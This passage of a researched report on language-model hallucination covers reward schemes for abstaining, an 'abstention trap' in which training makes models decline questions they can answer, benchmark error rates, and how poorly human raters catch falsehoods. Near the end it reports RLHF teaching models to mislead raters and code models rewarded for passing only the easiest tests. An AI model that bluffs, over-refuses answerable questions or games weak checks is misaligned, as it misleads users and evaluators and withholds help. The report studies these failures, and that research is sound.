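This is above zero exactly when q > λ/(1 + λ). C. K. Chow worked out the theory behind this threshold in 1970, and some school examinations use the same idea.

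| Penalty λ | Answer if the chance of being right exceeds | Average score at a 60% chance | At 80% | At 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.0 | −1.0 | 0.5 |

Examiners can get the same effect without negative marks by giving λ/(1 + λ) of a mark for an abstention and zero for an error. If "I don't know" earns three quarters of a mark, answering raises the expected score only when the answer has more than a 75% chance of being right.

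The rule allows some falsehoods. With λ at 1, a model that followed it perfectly would answer every question it had a 60% chance of getting right, and four in ten of those answers would be false. A higher penalty removes more falsehoods, but also more correct answers. The rule also depends on the model being able to tell, at least implicitly, how likely it is to be right.

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested the rule with λ = 1. In the group of eight answers described earlier, this scoring gives right answers an advantage of 1.60, wrong answers −0.73, and "I don't know" 0.44. Abstaining has a positive advantage whenever wrong answers outnumber right ones in a group, which is equivalent to the 50% threshold.

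The team compared this three-way reward with a right-or-wrong reward on four sets of factual questions. The table gives the averages when the models had no documents to consult.

| Model and training | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before training | 32% | 53% | 15% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, right-or-wrong reward | 37% | 63% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, TruthRL | 31% | 21% | 49% |
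| Qwen2.5 7B, before training | 23% | 61% | 16% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, right-or-wrong reward | 29% | 71% | 1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, TruthRL | 19% | 13% | 69% |

The right-or-wrong reward made both models more accurate, but it also made them state more falsehoods because they stopped declining to answer. TruthRL cut Llama's wrong answers by more than half and lowered its right answers by one percentage point. With retrieved documents, the model could improve on both measures. On CRAG, one of the four sets, Llama's wrong answers fell from 43.5% to 19.4% and its right answers rose from 48.8% to 56.6%.

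This is good evidence that a model can learn when to abstain from answering by using its own successes and failures, without anyone listing what it knows. But when the trained models answered without documents, about 40% of their answers were wrong. On MuSiQue, where each question requires combining several facts, the trained Qwen model answered only 9% of the questions and got more than half of those wrong.

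### How models end up answering almost nothing

In 2026, several teams found that this kind of training is hard to control. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *KARL*, trained models with TruthRL's reward. In the early steps, abstentions rose quickly while right answers declined, and the model often ended up abstaining on every question, which they call the "abstention trap". Once every attempt in a group is "I don't know", all the scores are equal and learning stops.

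The trap arises because a weak model, early in training, produces many groups that contain wrong answers and abstentions but no right answers. Abstaining always has a positive advantage in these groups, so training pushes the model strongly and consistently towards it before the model has had much chance to discover which questions it can answer.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, found that a small increase in the reward for abstaining can make a model abstain much more often. They trained separate copies of a Qwen model with a reward of 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and varied the reward for abstaining between copies. When abstaining also earned −1, the model answered nearly every question. When abstaining earned −0.9, the share of questions it answered fell abruptly. Raising the reward further, up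 to 0, made little consistent difference.

Under these scores, the model should have gone on answering almost everything. Abstaining scored −0.9, so answering had the higher expected score whenever the chance of being right exceeded 5%.

*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) identifies GRPO's division by the standard deviation of a group's scores as a cause. In a group with four wrong answers and four abstentions, each abstention gets an advantage of +1 and each wrong answer gets −1, whether abstaining scores 0.1, 1 or 9 more than a wrong answer. Whenever a group contains only two different scores, the division removes the size of the gap between them, and He and colleagues found that groups with three different scores are rare. In most groups, therefore, the algorithm responds only to the order of the outcomes, whatever size of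 penalty the developer chooses.

### Why the lost answers don't come back

*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) explains why a model that has stopped answering tends to stay that way. Let p be the probability that the model answers. Training changes p through an internal number, and a small change in that number changes p in proportion to p(1 − p). This factor is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but only about 0.001 at p = 0.001. So when the model rarely answers, the reward for correct answers has very little effect on p.

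The penalty for drifting from the starting model works against this, since that model answered most questions, but it acts through the same internal number and so weakens by the same factor. It is also small to begin with. If a model used to answer 88% of questions and now answers none, the penalty on the choice of whether to answer is only about 2.1β, where β is the penalty's weight. With β at 0.01, that is about 0.02 points per question.

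In Che and colleagues' analysis, collapse requires three things:

- Answering every question would lose points on average.
- Abstaining is a separate choice that the model makes during training.
- The questions share part of the mechanism that makes this choice, so learning to decline hard questions also makes the model decline easy ones.

The average score meanwhile climbs from below zero towards zero, so somebody watching the training curve would think that the model was improving.

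To test this, they trained a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters on a mixture of easy and hard trivia questions. The model had to choose between answering and refusing with its first token, which let them measure p exactly. They also set aside 500 questions that the model could answer well. Within ten training steps, the median probability of answering these fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less. The model still had the knowledge, since it was right 94% to 97% of the time when they forced it to answer. In a control run, they removed the reward signal from only the hard questions and the median stayed at 1.000, so training on the hard questions had caused the model to refuse the easy ones.

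In a single run, a larger model with 7 billion parameters collapsed just as fast, answered almost nothing for about 6,000 steps, and then recovered. Collapse may therefore be temporary, but few developers would wait that long for a model that seems to have stopped learning.

Che and colleagues also found that the penalty can fail in the opposite direction, when a model rarely answers. In a group of eight with seven abstentions and one wrong answer, the wrong answer's advantage is −2.65 whether the penalty λ is 1 or 9. Every penalty then acts like a penalty of 1, and the threshold for answering moves to 50%. A developer who set λ to 9 to get answers at least 90% likely to be right would be training the model to give even answers that are 55% likely to be right.

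TruthRL's success is compatible with this. Wei and colleagues used λ = 1, so replacing the penalty with 1 does no harm. A model could perhaps also answer all their training questions without losing points overall, particularly with documents to consult. Che and colleagues, by contrast, built their training mixture so that answering everything would lose points, and they tested only one family of models and one rigid form of refusal. Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained nine models with TruthRL's reward, each on a different combination of starting model and question set. These models answered between 20% and 90% of the questions, so total silence is not the usual result. The more common problem seems to be that developers can't choose how often the model will answer. For the Qwen model on TriviaQA, abstention rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 imply confidence thresholds of 25%, 50% and 75%, yet the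 three trained models answered 74%, 73% and 73% of the questions.

Gao and colleagues' own remedy bases the reward for abstaining on the whole group of attempts at a question. Abstaining scores −1 if at least one attempt is right, since the model can apparently answer the question, and +1 if none is. An earlier training stage scores answers only as right or wrong, using part of the data, so that the model first learns what it can answer. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, Llama trained this way answered 42.7% of questions correctly and 16.7% incorrectly, compared with 34.9% and 11.5% with TruthRL's reward.

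This reward should produce more of both. A model with a 20% chance of getting a question right will succeed at least once in eight attempts 83% of the time. Whenever a group of eight includes a correct answer, abstaining scores as badly as a wrong answer, so the model learns to keep guessing at a question it usually gets wrong. Gao and colleagues' method therefore protects correct answers partly by accepting a lower threshold for answering, which may be reasonable for trivia but not for medicine.

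### Rewarding accurate confidence

Another approach is to stop the model from abstaining during training. It always answers, but it also has to state how confident it is, and somebody can later withhold the answers with low confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, introduced a reward for this, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sets out as

reward = y − (c − y)²

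where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the stated confidence, between 0 and 1. The squared term is the Brier score, which meteorologists have used since 1950 to grade forecasts.

A model maximises this reward by reporting its true chance of being right. If that chance is 70%, reporting 70% gives an average reward of 0.49, compared with 0.40 for reporting 100% and 0.45 for reporting 50%. An honest model with a chance q of being right gets an average reward of q², so it also gains by becoming more accurate.

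The choice of scoring formula can affect whether a model tries to be right. Like the Brier score, the logarithmic score rewards honest forecasts, but its penalty for a confident error has no upper limit. Damani and colleagues compared the two on a toy task in which the model could pick one of several options or give an invalid one. With the Brier score, the model was right 34.4% of the time and its stated confidence was accurate. With the logarithmic score, it gave the invalid option nearly every time and reported zero confidence. It was never right, but its stated confidence was perfectly accurate. Under the logarithmic version, an honest attempt with a 34.4% chance of success earns about −0.30, less than the 0 earned by a deliberate failure. The same attempt earns 0.12 under the Brier version.

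Che and colleagues also recommend giving the first term, y, a weight above 1. With a weight of exactly 1, the average reward of q² is almost flat near zero, so a model that is nearly always wrong gains almost nothing from small improvements. With a weight of 2, their smaller model became both more accurate and better calibrated. At a threshold set afterwards, it answered 78% to 81% of the questions, up from 47%. However, they read the confidence from the model's internal state rather than asking the model to state it, so this is not yet evidence about what a model would tell a user.

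A well-calibrated model can still produce many falsehoods. As Kalai and colleagues note, a model that is always wrong and always reports zero confidence is perfectly calibrated. The reported confidence helps only if someone acts on it, and users may ignore it.

*CalibraRL* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) keeps abstention as an option but uses confidence to refine the scores. It estimates confidence from the average probability that the model gave to the tokens it wrote. A wrong answer scores −1.02 at 20% confidence and −1.41 at 90%. The score for abstaining depends on the other attempts at the same question. It is 0.46 when one of them is right and six are wrong, and −0.46 when six are right and one is wrong.

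On three sets of questions with retrieved passages, CalibraRL raised the accuracy of the questions Llama chose to answer to 69%, from 65% with TruthRL's reward, and Qwen's to 65%, from 60%. Most of Llama's improvement came from declining more often, since its share of right answers minus its share of wrong ones was about 22 percentage points with either method. Qwen improved on that measure as well. CalibraRL also cut the gap between confidence and accuracy by an average of 30.8% compared with the untrained models, but Llama's gap was still large, at 19 percentage points on Natural Questions and 35 on HotpotQA.

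*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) similarly adjusts abstention based on how often the model's other attempts succeed. Its method beat TruthRL's reward on only 17 of 31 sets of test questions, in a single training run.

Models may not need training to abstain. Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained models only to be accurate, then used a separate program to estimate how reliable each answer was and withheld the doubtful ones. In their best version, the program was a simple statistical classifier that read the model's internal state. At equal rates of answering, the share of wrong answers was 1.5 percentage points lower on average than with TruthRL-style training, and lower in 17 of 27 comparisons. The average advantage came from one model that reasons before answering, while the method did very slightly worse on the other two models.

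In their analysis of TruthRL, about 84% of the answers it withheld would have been wrong, and a good filter applied to the untrained model did equally well. TruthRL's remaining advantage came from answering more accurately, not from choosing better which answers to withhold. If this holds for larger models, much of what looks like learned humility is improved accuracy plus a signal of doubt that the model already had. A filter is also the more practical choice at present because a company can change its threshold without retraining the model.

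### Telling the model what an error costs

A third possibility is to state the threshold in the question. A nurse checking a dose and a novelist looking for ideas could then get different behaviour from the same model. Earlier researchers tried to train this by picking a target accuracy at random, putting it in the prompt and setting the penalty to match. The target did not affect the model's behaviour, and some researchers concluded that the task was too hard for a single model.

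He and colleagues showed that it isn't. They removed the division by the standard deviation so that a large penalty had a large effect. But the penalty is 9 for a target of 90% and 99 for a target of 99%, so a few questions with high targets can dominate the training. They therefore gradually scaled down the rewards for high targets during training. This multiplies all three scores for a question by the same number, so it doesn't change when answering scores better on average than saying "I don't know".

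They tested the result on eight benchmarks with a Qwen model of 4 billion parameters. As the target accuracy in the prompt rose from 10% to 90%, the model went from abstaining on about 19% of questions to about 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. That is still well short of the 90% target, so users couldn't treat the target as a guarantee.

Kalai and colleagues want benchmarks to work this way too. They call a test an "open rubric" if the model is told how errors and abstentions will be scored. In an experiment published in *Nature*, they examined whether a test would encourage a developer to adopt a simple safeguard, in which the model answers twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. The experiment used the 4,326 short factual questions of SimpleQA and four models from different companies, and it involved no training.

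Without an open rubric, the safeguard reduced GPT-5's accuracy from 0.49 to 0.42, so a developer competing on accuracy would reject it. With a penalty of 1 for each error, GPT-5's score rose from 0.05 to 0.28. These figures imply that wrong answers fell from 44% to 14% of all questions, so the safeguard removed 7 right answers and 30 wrong ones per 100 questions. Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 also lost some right answers but avoided a larger number of wrong ones.

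When Kalai and colleagues added the rubric to the questions, the safeguard improved every model's score at every penalty they tried. With no penalty, GPT-5 went from 0.50 to 0.51, partly because they changed the safeguard for this case so that the model, now instructed never to abstain, picked the better of its two answers. That change seems fair, because a system given the rules can adapt to them, but it means the procedures being compared aren't identical.

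The rubric can also change which model looks better. On the plain questions, o4-mini was right 20.6% of the time and wrong 76.8%, while GPT-5-mini was right 16.0% and wrong 20.8%. When told that only right answers counted, GPT-5-mini guessed too and came out ahead, 21.8% to 20.2%, so its lower score on the plain questions had come from caution.

Telling the models the penalty for a wrong answer did not make them cautious enough. At a penalty of 1, it raised GPT-5's score without the safeguard from 0.05 to 0.18. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by not answering any questions.

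The main objection to open rubrics is that people rarely state a threshold when they ask a question, so a model could do well on them and still bluff in ordinary conversation. Kalai and colleagues accept that tests without a stated rubric are closer to real use. They suggest that such tests could apply penalties suited to each context, but admit that assessing different harms is difficult. A company could also put a default threshold in the hidden instructions of a medical assistant, for example. Either way, someone still has to decide how bad each kind of error is, which an answer key can't determine.

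### Mathematics, and why most facts are harder

Trial and error works best in mathematics, because the check can be almost perfect. A proof checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps by fixed rules. Guessing rarely produces a valid proof, whereas a model that guesses on a multiple-choice test with four options will be right about a quarter of the time. The main remaining risk is that the model proves a formal statement that doesn't mean what the person intended.

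Weaker checks lose some of this advantage even in mathematics. Many benchmarks use a language model to decide whether two answers, such as 1.5 and 3/2, are equivalent. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that these judges make mistakes and sometimes mark long incorrect answers as right. Training against such a judge can therefore reward bluffing even when the correct answer is known.

A proof checker can also be used after training. A system can test its own proof before showing it and withhold it if it fails, so the model doesn't need to have learned when to abstain. An answer key covers only the questions in it, so on any other question the model has only its own uncertainty to use in deciding whether to answer.

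Most factual claims have no equivalent of the proof checker because they depend on what happened in the world. Checking them requires finding a record, which can be missing, out of date or wrong. The experiments above avoided this by using short questions whose answers people had already looked up. Most still needed a language model to compare each answer with the reference. The judge that Pan and colleagues used for their tests agreed with human annotators 82.3% of the time.

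Longer answers are even harder to grade because, as Schulman pointed out, they are rarely entirely wrong. Developers can have software check each claim separately, but the software needs reliable sources and makes its own errors. For many questions, the training signal still comes from a person's judgement of whether the answer seems right.

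## How often do current models still state falsehoods?

Published hallucination rates for models released since mid-2025 range from about 1% to 97%. Much of that spread comes from differences in how hard the questions were and in the denominator used to calculate each rate.

### A percentage of what?

Suppose a model is asked 100 questions. It gets 60 right and 20 wrong, and says "I don't know" to the other 20. It gave false answers to 20% of all the questions, 25% of the 80 it tried to answer, and 50% of the 40 it didn't answer correctly. Researchers use the name "hallucination rate" for all three figures, and the choice of figure can change which of several models looks best.

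| Results on 100 questions | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of attempted answers | Wrong, of questions not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A: 60 right, 20 wrong, 20 declined | 20% | 25% | 50% |
| Model B: 90 right, 8 wrong, 2 declined | 8% | 8% | 80% |
| Model C: 5 right, 5 wrong, 90 declined | 5% | 50% | 5% |

Model B answers the most questions correctly and is seldom wrong, but when it lacks an answer it nearly always makes one up instead of declining. Model C states the fewest falsehoods because it answers very few questions, and half of its answers are wrong. Somebody deciding whether to trust an answer needs to know what share of the model's attempted answers are wrong. Among the questions a model fails to answer correctly, the share it answers wrongly rather than declines measures how it behaves when it lacks an answer.

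That last measure can get worse as a model improves. If model A learned the answers to ten of the questions it had declined, it would have 70 right, 20 wrong and 10 declined. It would still give 20 wrong answers, but its rate on this measure would rise from 50% to 67%.

### AA-Omniscience: short questions from memory

The most widely tracked of these figures uses that measure. In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) at Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, introduced a test of 6,000 short questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. A program wrote the questions from authoritative sources, and the team kept those that only an expert should be able to answer and that leading models found difficult. For example, models must give the energy content of coal coke to one decimal place.

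The models have no web search or other tools. Their instructions tell them to answer only if confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong. Another model then grades each answer as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted, and the team calculates

hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted)

net score = 100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions

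The net score subtracts one point for each error, like the penalty of λ = 1 in the training experiments. In November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero, so a program that declined every question would have scored zero and ranked fourth.

The rates still varied widely in June 2026. *Bigger models are not the way* (2026), a developer's blog post on arrowtsx.dev, quotes Artificial Analysis' figures as 28% for GLM-5.2, 36% for Claude Opus 4.8, 48% for Claude Fable 5, 86% for GPT-5.5 and 94% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The post concludes that very large models never learned to say "I don't know". But these percentages leave out every question a model got right, so they can't show which model states the most falsehoods.

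The share of wrong answers can be calculated from the share of right answers and either the hallucination rate or the net score. For example, a model that answered 79% right and had a net score of 67 got 12% wrong (79 − 67). The table gives rounded figures for models where this calculation is possible. Version 1.1 is a revised test from October 2026.

| Model | Version | Right, per 100 questions | Wrong, per 100 questions | Hallucination rate |
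|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 1 | 16 | 22 | 26% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 1 | 36 | 31 | 49% |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 39 | 39 | 64% |
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 1 | 39 | 49 | 81% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1 | 56 | 40 | 88% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 55 | 22 | 50% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1 | 57 | 37 | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (maximum effort) | 1.1 | 79 | 12 | 57% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (medium effort) | 1.1 | 66 at most | under 5 | 4% |

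Claude 4.5 Haiku had a far lower hallucination rate than GPT-5 and gave fewer than half as many wrong answers, because it attempted far fewer questions. When either model did answer, it was wrong about half the time.

When Artificial Analysis listed GPT-5.5, its 57% accuracy was the highest on the leaderboard, so its 86% hallucination rate doesn't reflect a lack of knowledge. The rate is still a poor result, because Gemini 3.1 Pro was almost as accurate and gave about 15 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions.

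On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* leaderboard, Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, and Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy and net score. The top three net scores, 67, 65 and 64, all belong to settings of Fable 5.2. The table lists Carbon's accuracy as at most about 66% because, with a 4% hallucination rate, a higher accuracy would have put its net score above 64. Carbon therefore gives fewer wrong answers than Fable 5.2 but also fewer right ones, so which is better depends on how harmful an error is.

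A model can have a low hallucination rate without knowing much. LFM3-1.7B, which is small enough to run on a phone, ranks third on the same list at 8%. Near the end of version 1, Artificial Analysis ranked another tiny model, MiniCPM5-1B, first with 1%. A model of that size can't know many answers to questions meant for experts, so it must have declined nearly all of them.

The two versions of the test are not directly comparable. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 1.1 has 3,000 questions. The company removed 600 questions that it had already published and others that had become too easy, corrected ambiguous questions, and added new ones. Most models score lower as a result. Version 1.1 also uses a different grading model from the one in the 2025 paper.

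Removing easy questions should reduce a model's accuracy more than it changes its hallucination rate, since the rate excludes questions the model answers correctly. A change of questions also seems unlikely to explain a gap as large as the one between GPT-5.5's 86% and Carbon's 4%. But the two figures come from different companies' models on different sets of questions, so they don't show one model's improvement over five months.

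Artificial Analysis also now rewards cautious training in its overall Intelligence Index, which gives accuracy on this test a weight of 10% and avoiding hallucinations a weight of 5%. The index therefore gives credit for abstaining, which Kalai and colleagues had complained that hardly any influential benchmark did.

### HalluHard: long answers with citations

People often ask for explanations rather than single facts, and they ask follow-up questions. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested models in conversations of this kind, using 950 opening questions: 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. Another model played the user and wrote two follow-ups, so each conversation had three turns. Every question included an instruction to cite sources for factual claims.

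In law, research and medicine, a judging program broke each answer into individual claims, searched the web and read the cited documents in full. It counted a claim as a hallucination if the cited source didn't exist or didn't support it. To limit costs, Fan and colleagues used 100 opening questions in each of these subjects and sampled up to five claims per answer, for at most 1,500 claims per model and subject. In programming, they counted a whole answer as a hallucination if it contained an invented package, import or function call.

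| Model | Average | Programming | Law | Medicine | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 58.8% | 36.8% | 46.4% | 72.7% | 79.4% |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning | 53.8% | 32.2% | 33.5% | 74.0% | 75.3% |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning and web search | 38.2% | 15.8% | 35.6% | 48.8% | 52.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.0% | 25.7% | 44.8% | 85.6% | 84.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, web search | 30.2% | 29.0% | 33.0% | 29.2% | 29.6% |

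These were among the best results. GPT-5-nano, a small model, reached 96.9% on research questions. All the models date from 2025 or the first weeks of 2026, so newer ones may do considerably better.

The percentages are higher than the share of claims that are false, because a true statement also counts as a hallucination if the model credits it to the wrong paper, or to a paper that discusses something else. Fan and colleagues based their definition on citations, which anyone can check, because nobody can inspect a company's training data to see whether a model had a basis for what it wrote.

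One example shows how easy it is to miss a false claim about a real source. A model cited the paper that introduced SimpleQA, with the correct authors and year, but described the benchmark as covering time-sensitive knowledge. The paper says the benchmark's answers should not change over time. A reader who checked only that the paper existed would have accepted the claim.

Judging these claims is also difficult for people. Two postgraduates needed about ten hours to judge around 120 claims from ten answers, and they agreed 92.5% of the time on whether a source supported a claim. The judging program agreed with their joint verdicts 87.9% of the time. That is accurate enough to distinguish a rate of 30% from one of 60%, but perhaps not from one of 33%. The check covered only research questions.

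In the subjects that required citations, hallucinations also became more common in later turns of a conversation. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references from the first turn reappeared later, because the model's earlier answers are part of the input for its next one. In programming, hallucinations became less common over the conversation, which Fan and colleagues attribute to requests that started broad ("build X") and narrowed to fixing one function.

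The difficulty of the task matters at least as much as the model. On LongFact, which asks for long answers about well-documented topics, OpenAI reported error rates of around 1% for its GPT-5 models without web search. On HalluHard's medical questions, GPT-5's error rate was 92.8%. With search, GPT-5 answers 95.1% of SimpleQA's short questions correctly. About 3% of SimpleQA's official answers are thought to be faulty, so there is hardly any room for improvement on that test.

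### OpenAI's reversal in 2025, and its newest model

Newer models have not always been more truthful. In April 2025 OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini, which reason at length before answering. According to their system card, the safety report released with them, o3 hallucinated on 33% of the questions in PersonQA, a test about public figures, and o4-mini on 48%. The earlier reasoning model o1 had hallucinated on 16%.

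But o3 also got more questions right, 59% against o1's 47%. If the rates of right and wrong answers are both shares of all questions, o1 left 37 questions in 100 without a right or wrong answer, and o3 left only 8. Per 100 questions, o3 therefore gave 12 more right answers and 17 more wrong ones. OpenAI gave much the same explanation, that o3 makes more claims overall and so makes more right and wrong ones. That explanation doesn't fit o4-mini, which got only 36% right. OpenAI put that down to its smaller size, since small models know less about the world.

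The reversal happened largely because o3 answered more readily than o1, though its additional answers were also less accurate than the ones o1 gave. One would expect this from training that rewards right answers and does not penalize wrong ones, but OpenAI did not publish an experiment that would confirm this as the cause.

Fan and colleagues found that reasoning no longer had this effect in GPT-5.2, which hallucinated less with reasoning than without it. On a separate set of 350 short questions about obscure or invented things, it also abstained more often with reasoning, especially on obscure facts. Models still guessed readily in other conditions, as GPT-5's 81% and GPT-5.5's 86% on AA-Omniscience show.

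According to *Enterprise AI Hallucinations Now Have Layered Controls* (Blake, 2026), GPT-6.1 Terra, released on 26 October 2026, cut the factual error rate on OpenAI's internal benchmarks from 53.6% to 16.7% at low reasoning effort. If OpenAI picked questions on which earlier models often failed, as the starting rate of 53.6% suggests, errors should be less common in ordinary use. The result therefore doesn't support Blake's claims that about one response in six fails and that 16.7% is the floor for what companies will see in practice.

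### What brought the rates down?

Developers change many things between one model and the next, including the training text, model size, feedback and tools. If the new model has a lower rate of falsehoods, we can't tell from that alone which change was responsible. Comparisons that switch one thing on or off in the same model are more informative, and HalluHard includes several.

Web search made the largest difference, cutting Claude Opus 4.5's average error rate from 60.0% to 30.2% with no further training. Fan and colleagues separated the errors on research questions into wrong references and references that didn't support the claim.

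| Research questions | Wrong reference | Claim not supported by its source |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, reasoning | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning and web search | 6.4% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, web search | 7.0% | 29.5% |

Search nearly eliminated invented papers, but the models still attributed details to real papers that didn't contain them. One reason is that many papers are available mainly as PDF files, which the models couldn't open from the links they found. Claude cited encyclopedias much more often than GPT-5.2 did, which probably explains part of its better result, because encyclopedia articles are easier to read in full and report correctly.

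The benefit of search also varied by subject. It did not help GPT-5.2 on legal questions, where its rate went from 33.5% to 35.6%, and Claude's rate on programming questions rose slightly. Search supplies documents, but the model still has to read them and keep to what they contain.

Longer reasoning had a smaller and less regular effect. On legal questions, GPT-5.2's rate was 46.4% with no reasoning, 28.8% with a little, 33.5% with a medium amount and 25.7% with the most. The level of reasoning effort made almost no difference for Claude Opus 4.5. DeepSeek's model did slightly worse with reasoning (76.8%) than without it (75.8%). Models that reasoned more also wrote longer answers with more references, which gave them more opportunities to be wrong. Because the rate is measured per claim, a longer answer could contain more falsehoods even when the rate is lower.

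Within each company's range, the larger models hallucinated less on HalluHard. For example, the hallucination rate was 85.1% for GPT-5-nano, 75.9% for GPT-5-mini and 71.8% for GPT-5. This counts against the blog's view that bigger models are less truthful. But models in the same range can also differ in their training text and feedback, so the comparison doesn't show the effect of size alone.

The most telling comparison for abstention is between two versions of Gemini. Artificial Analysis (2025) tested Gemini 3 Pro that November and found that it had the highest accuracy of any model but a hallucination rate of 88%. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reported that its successor's rate was 38 percentage points lower. Accuracy barely changed, from 56% to 55%, while the net score from Artificial Analysis rose from 16 to 33. Wrong answers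 therefore fell from about 40 per 100 questions to 22.

Better knowledge can't explain that drop, because Gemini 3.1 Pro got about one fewer question in 100 right than its predecessor. Web search can't either, since the test doesn't allow it. The newer model must have declined, or only partly answered, about 18 questions in 100 that its predecessor would have got wrong. The most likely cause seems to be a change in training after the model had acquired its knowledge. Rewards for abstaining could produce this pattern, but so could a change in how the model reasons before it answers, and the scores aren't enough to tell which it was.

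Claude's improvement looks different. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy near the end of version 1, at 67%, and Fable 5.2 reached 79% on version 1.1, where most models score lower than before. A gain that large on questions answered from memory must come mainly from knowing more or recalling it better. When Fable 5.2 doesn't get a question right, it still gives a wrong answer more often than not.

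An instruction can also reduce hallucinations without any training. Blake cites a study by First Page Sage, a marketing firm, in which a single request to flag uncertainty reduced them by 26.9%. In the same study, combining web retrieval with longer reasoning lowered the rate to 8.6%, though that figure doesn't show how much each contributed.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of feedback training. That would require training two copies of one model with the same data and tools but different rewards, as in the TruthRL experiments on much smaller models. Only the developers of the largest models can test whether penalizing errors accounts for much of those models' progress.

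## Can human raters tell true answers from false ones?

When there is no answer key, developers still train models on people's judgements. RLHF rewards whatever raters approve of, so a false answer they don't catch is rewarded as much as a true one. The method's effectiveness depends on how many falsehoods raters catch and whether training pushes models towards the ones they miss.

### Unaided raters

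In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) measured how well ordinary raters check facts. They had 475 people recruited online judge the accuracy of 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's Gemini models gave to users. The raters could search the web and spent a little over two minutes on each sentence. Individual verdicts matched those of a more carefully chosen group of raters 75.1% of the time, and the majority vote of the five or six people who judged each sentence matched 80.6% of the time. The mistakes included true sentences marked as false.

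In a later round, people from the same pool reached 82.7% individually. Jain and colleagues attribute the gain to practice, but these raters also worked at about half the earlier speed, so extra time may explain part of it. The postgraduates who checked citations for HalluHard worked about as slowly and seldom disagreed. Careful people with enough time seem to do this job fairly well, but training needs tens of thousands of labels.

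Raters' mistakes are also systematic. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) told language models to summarise news articles, describe products and write how-to guides, either "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively" or in a cautious, uncertain way. Crowd workers marked factual errors without seeing the instruction about tone, and the three researchers checked 300 of the answers themselves to estimate the true error rate.

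The crowd workers missed more of the factual errors when the writing was assertive. They also thought cautious answers contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, but the researchers found fewer, apparently because cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims. Complicated language had no such effect on how many factual errors the workers reported.

A separate group scored the same answers for overall quality. Quality and assertiveness scores had a correlation of 0.68, though this doesn't show which causes which, since good answers may simply sound more confident. In an earlier part of the study, Hosking and colleagues estimated how much each kind of error lowered the quality score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most, and factual errors lowered it much less. If raters treat "I don't know" like those refusals, they will score a confident guess higher.

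Hosking and colleagues also found that Llama 2 sounded more assertive than other models of equal rated quality. It was the only model in the tone experiment that they describe as trained with a large amount of human preference data. They rightly call this result preliminary, because the models differed in many other ways.

### What happens when a model trains against these weaknesses

Wen, Zhong and colleagues ran the best-known experiment on this question in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They trained two small open models, each with 7 billion parameters, and had people judge the models' answers before and after training.

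One task used QuALITY, a set of questions on passages of about 5,000 tokens. The model had to choose between two answers and argue for its choice. The 35 raters, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, could look at the passage but had three minutes to decide. Most people would need about 15 minutes to read the whole passage, so the raters had to skim.

The other task was to write programs for problems from APPS, a programming benchmark. Ten students with experience in Python had ten minutes to judge each program and could write and run tests. Wen and colleagues paid $3 for a correct verdict on a passage and $1.50 for a wrong one, and up to $9 for a correct verdict on a program.

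The training reward came from automatic stand-ins for raters. For the passages, the team tried two reward models. The task-specific one was trained on people's judgements of similar answers and arguments. The general one was trained on about 39,000 preference labels from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two models. For programs, the team first observed that raters wrote 2.4 simple tests on average. A program therefore earned the reward if it passed the two easiest tests for its problem, though it had to pass all of them, 34 on average, to count as correct.

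For each task, raters judged answers to 250 questions without knowing whether each answer came from the model before or after training. No rater saw the same question twice.

| Task and training reward | Rise in answers approved | Raters' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
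| Passages, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

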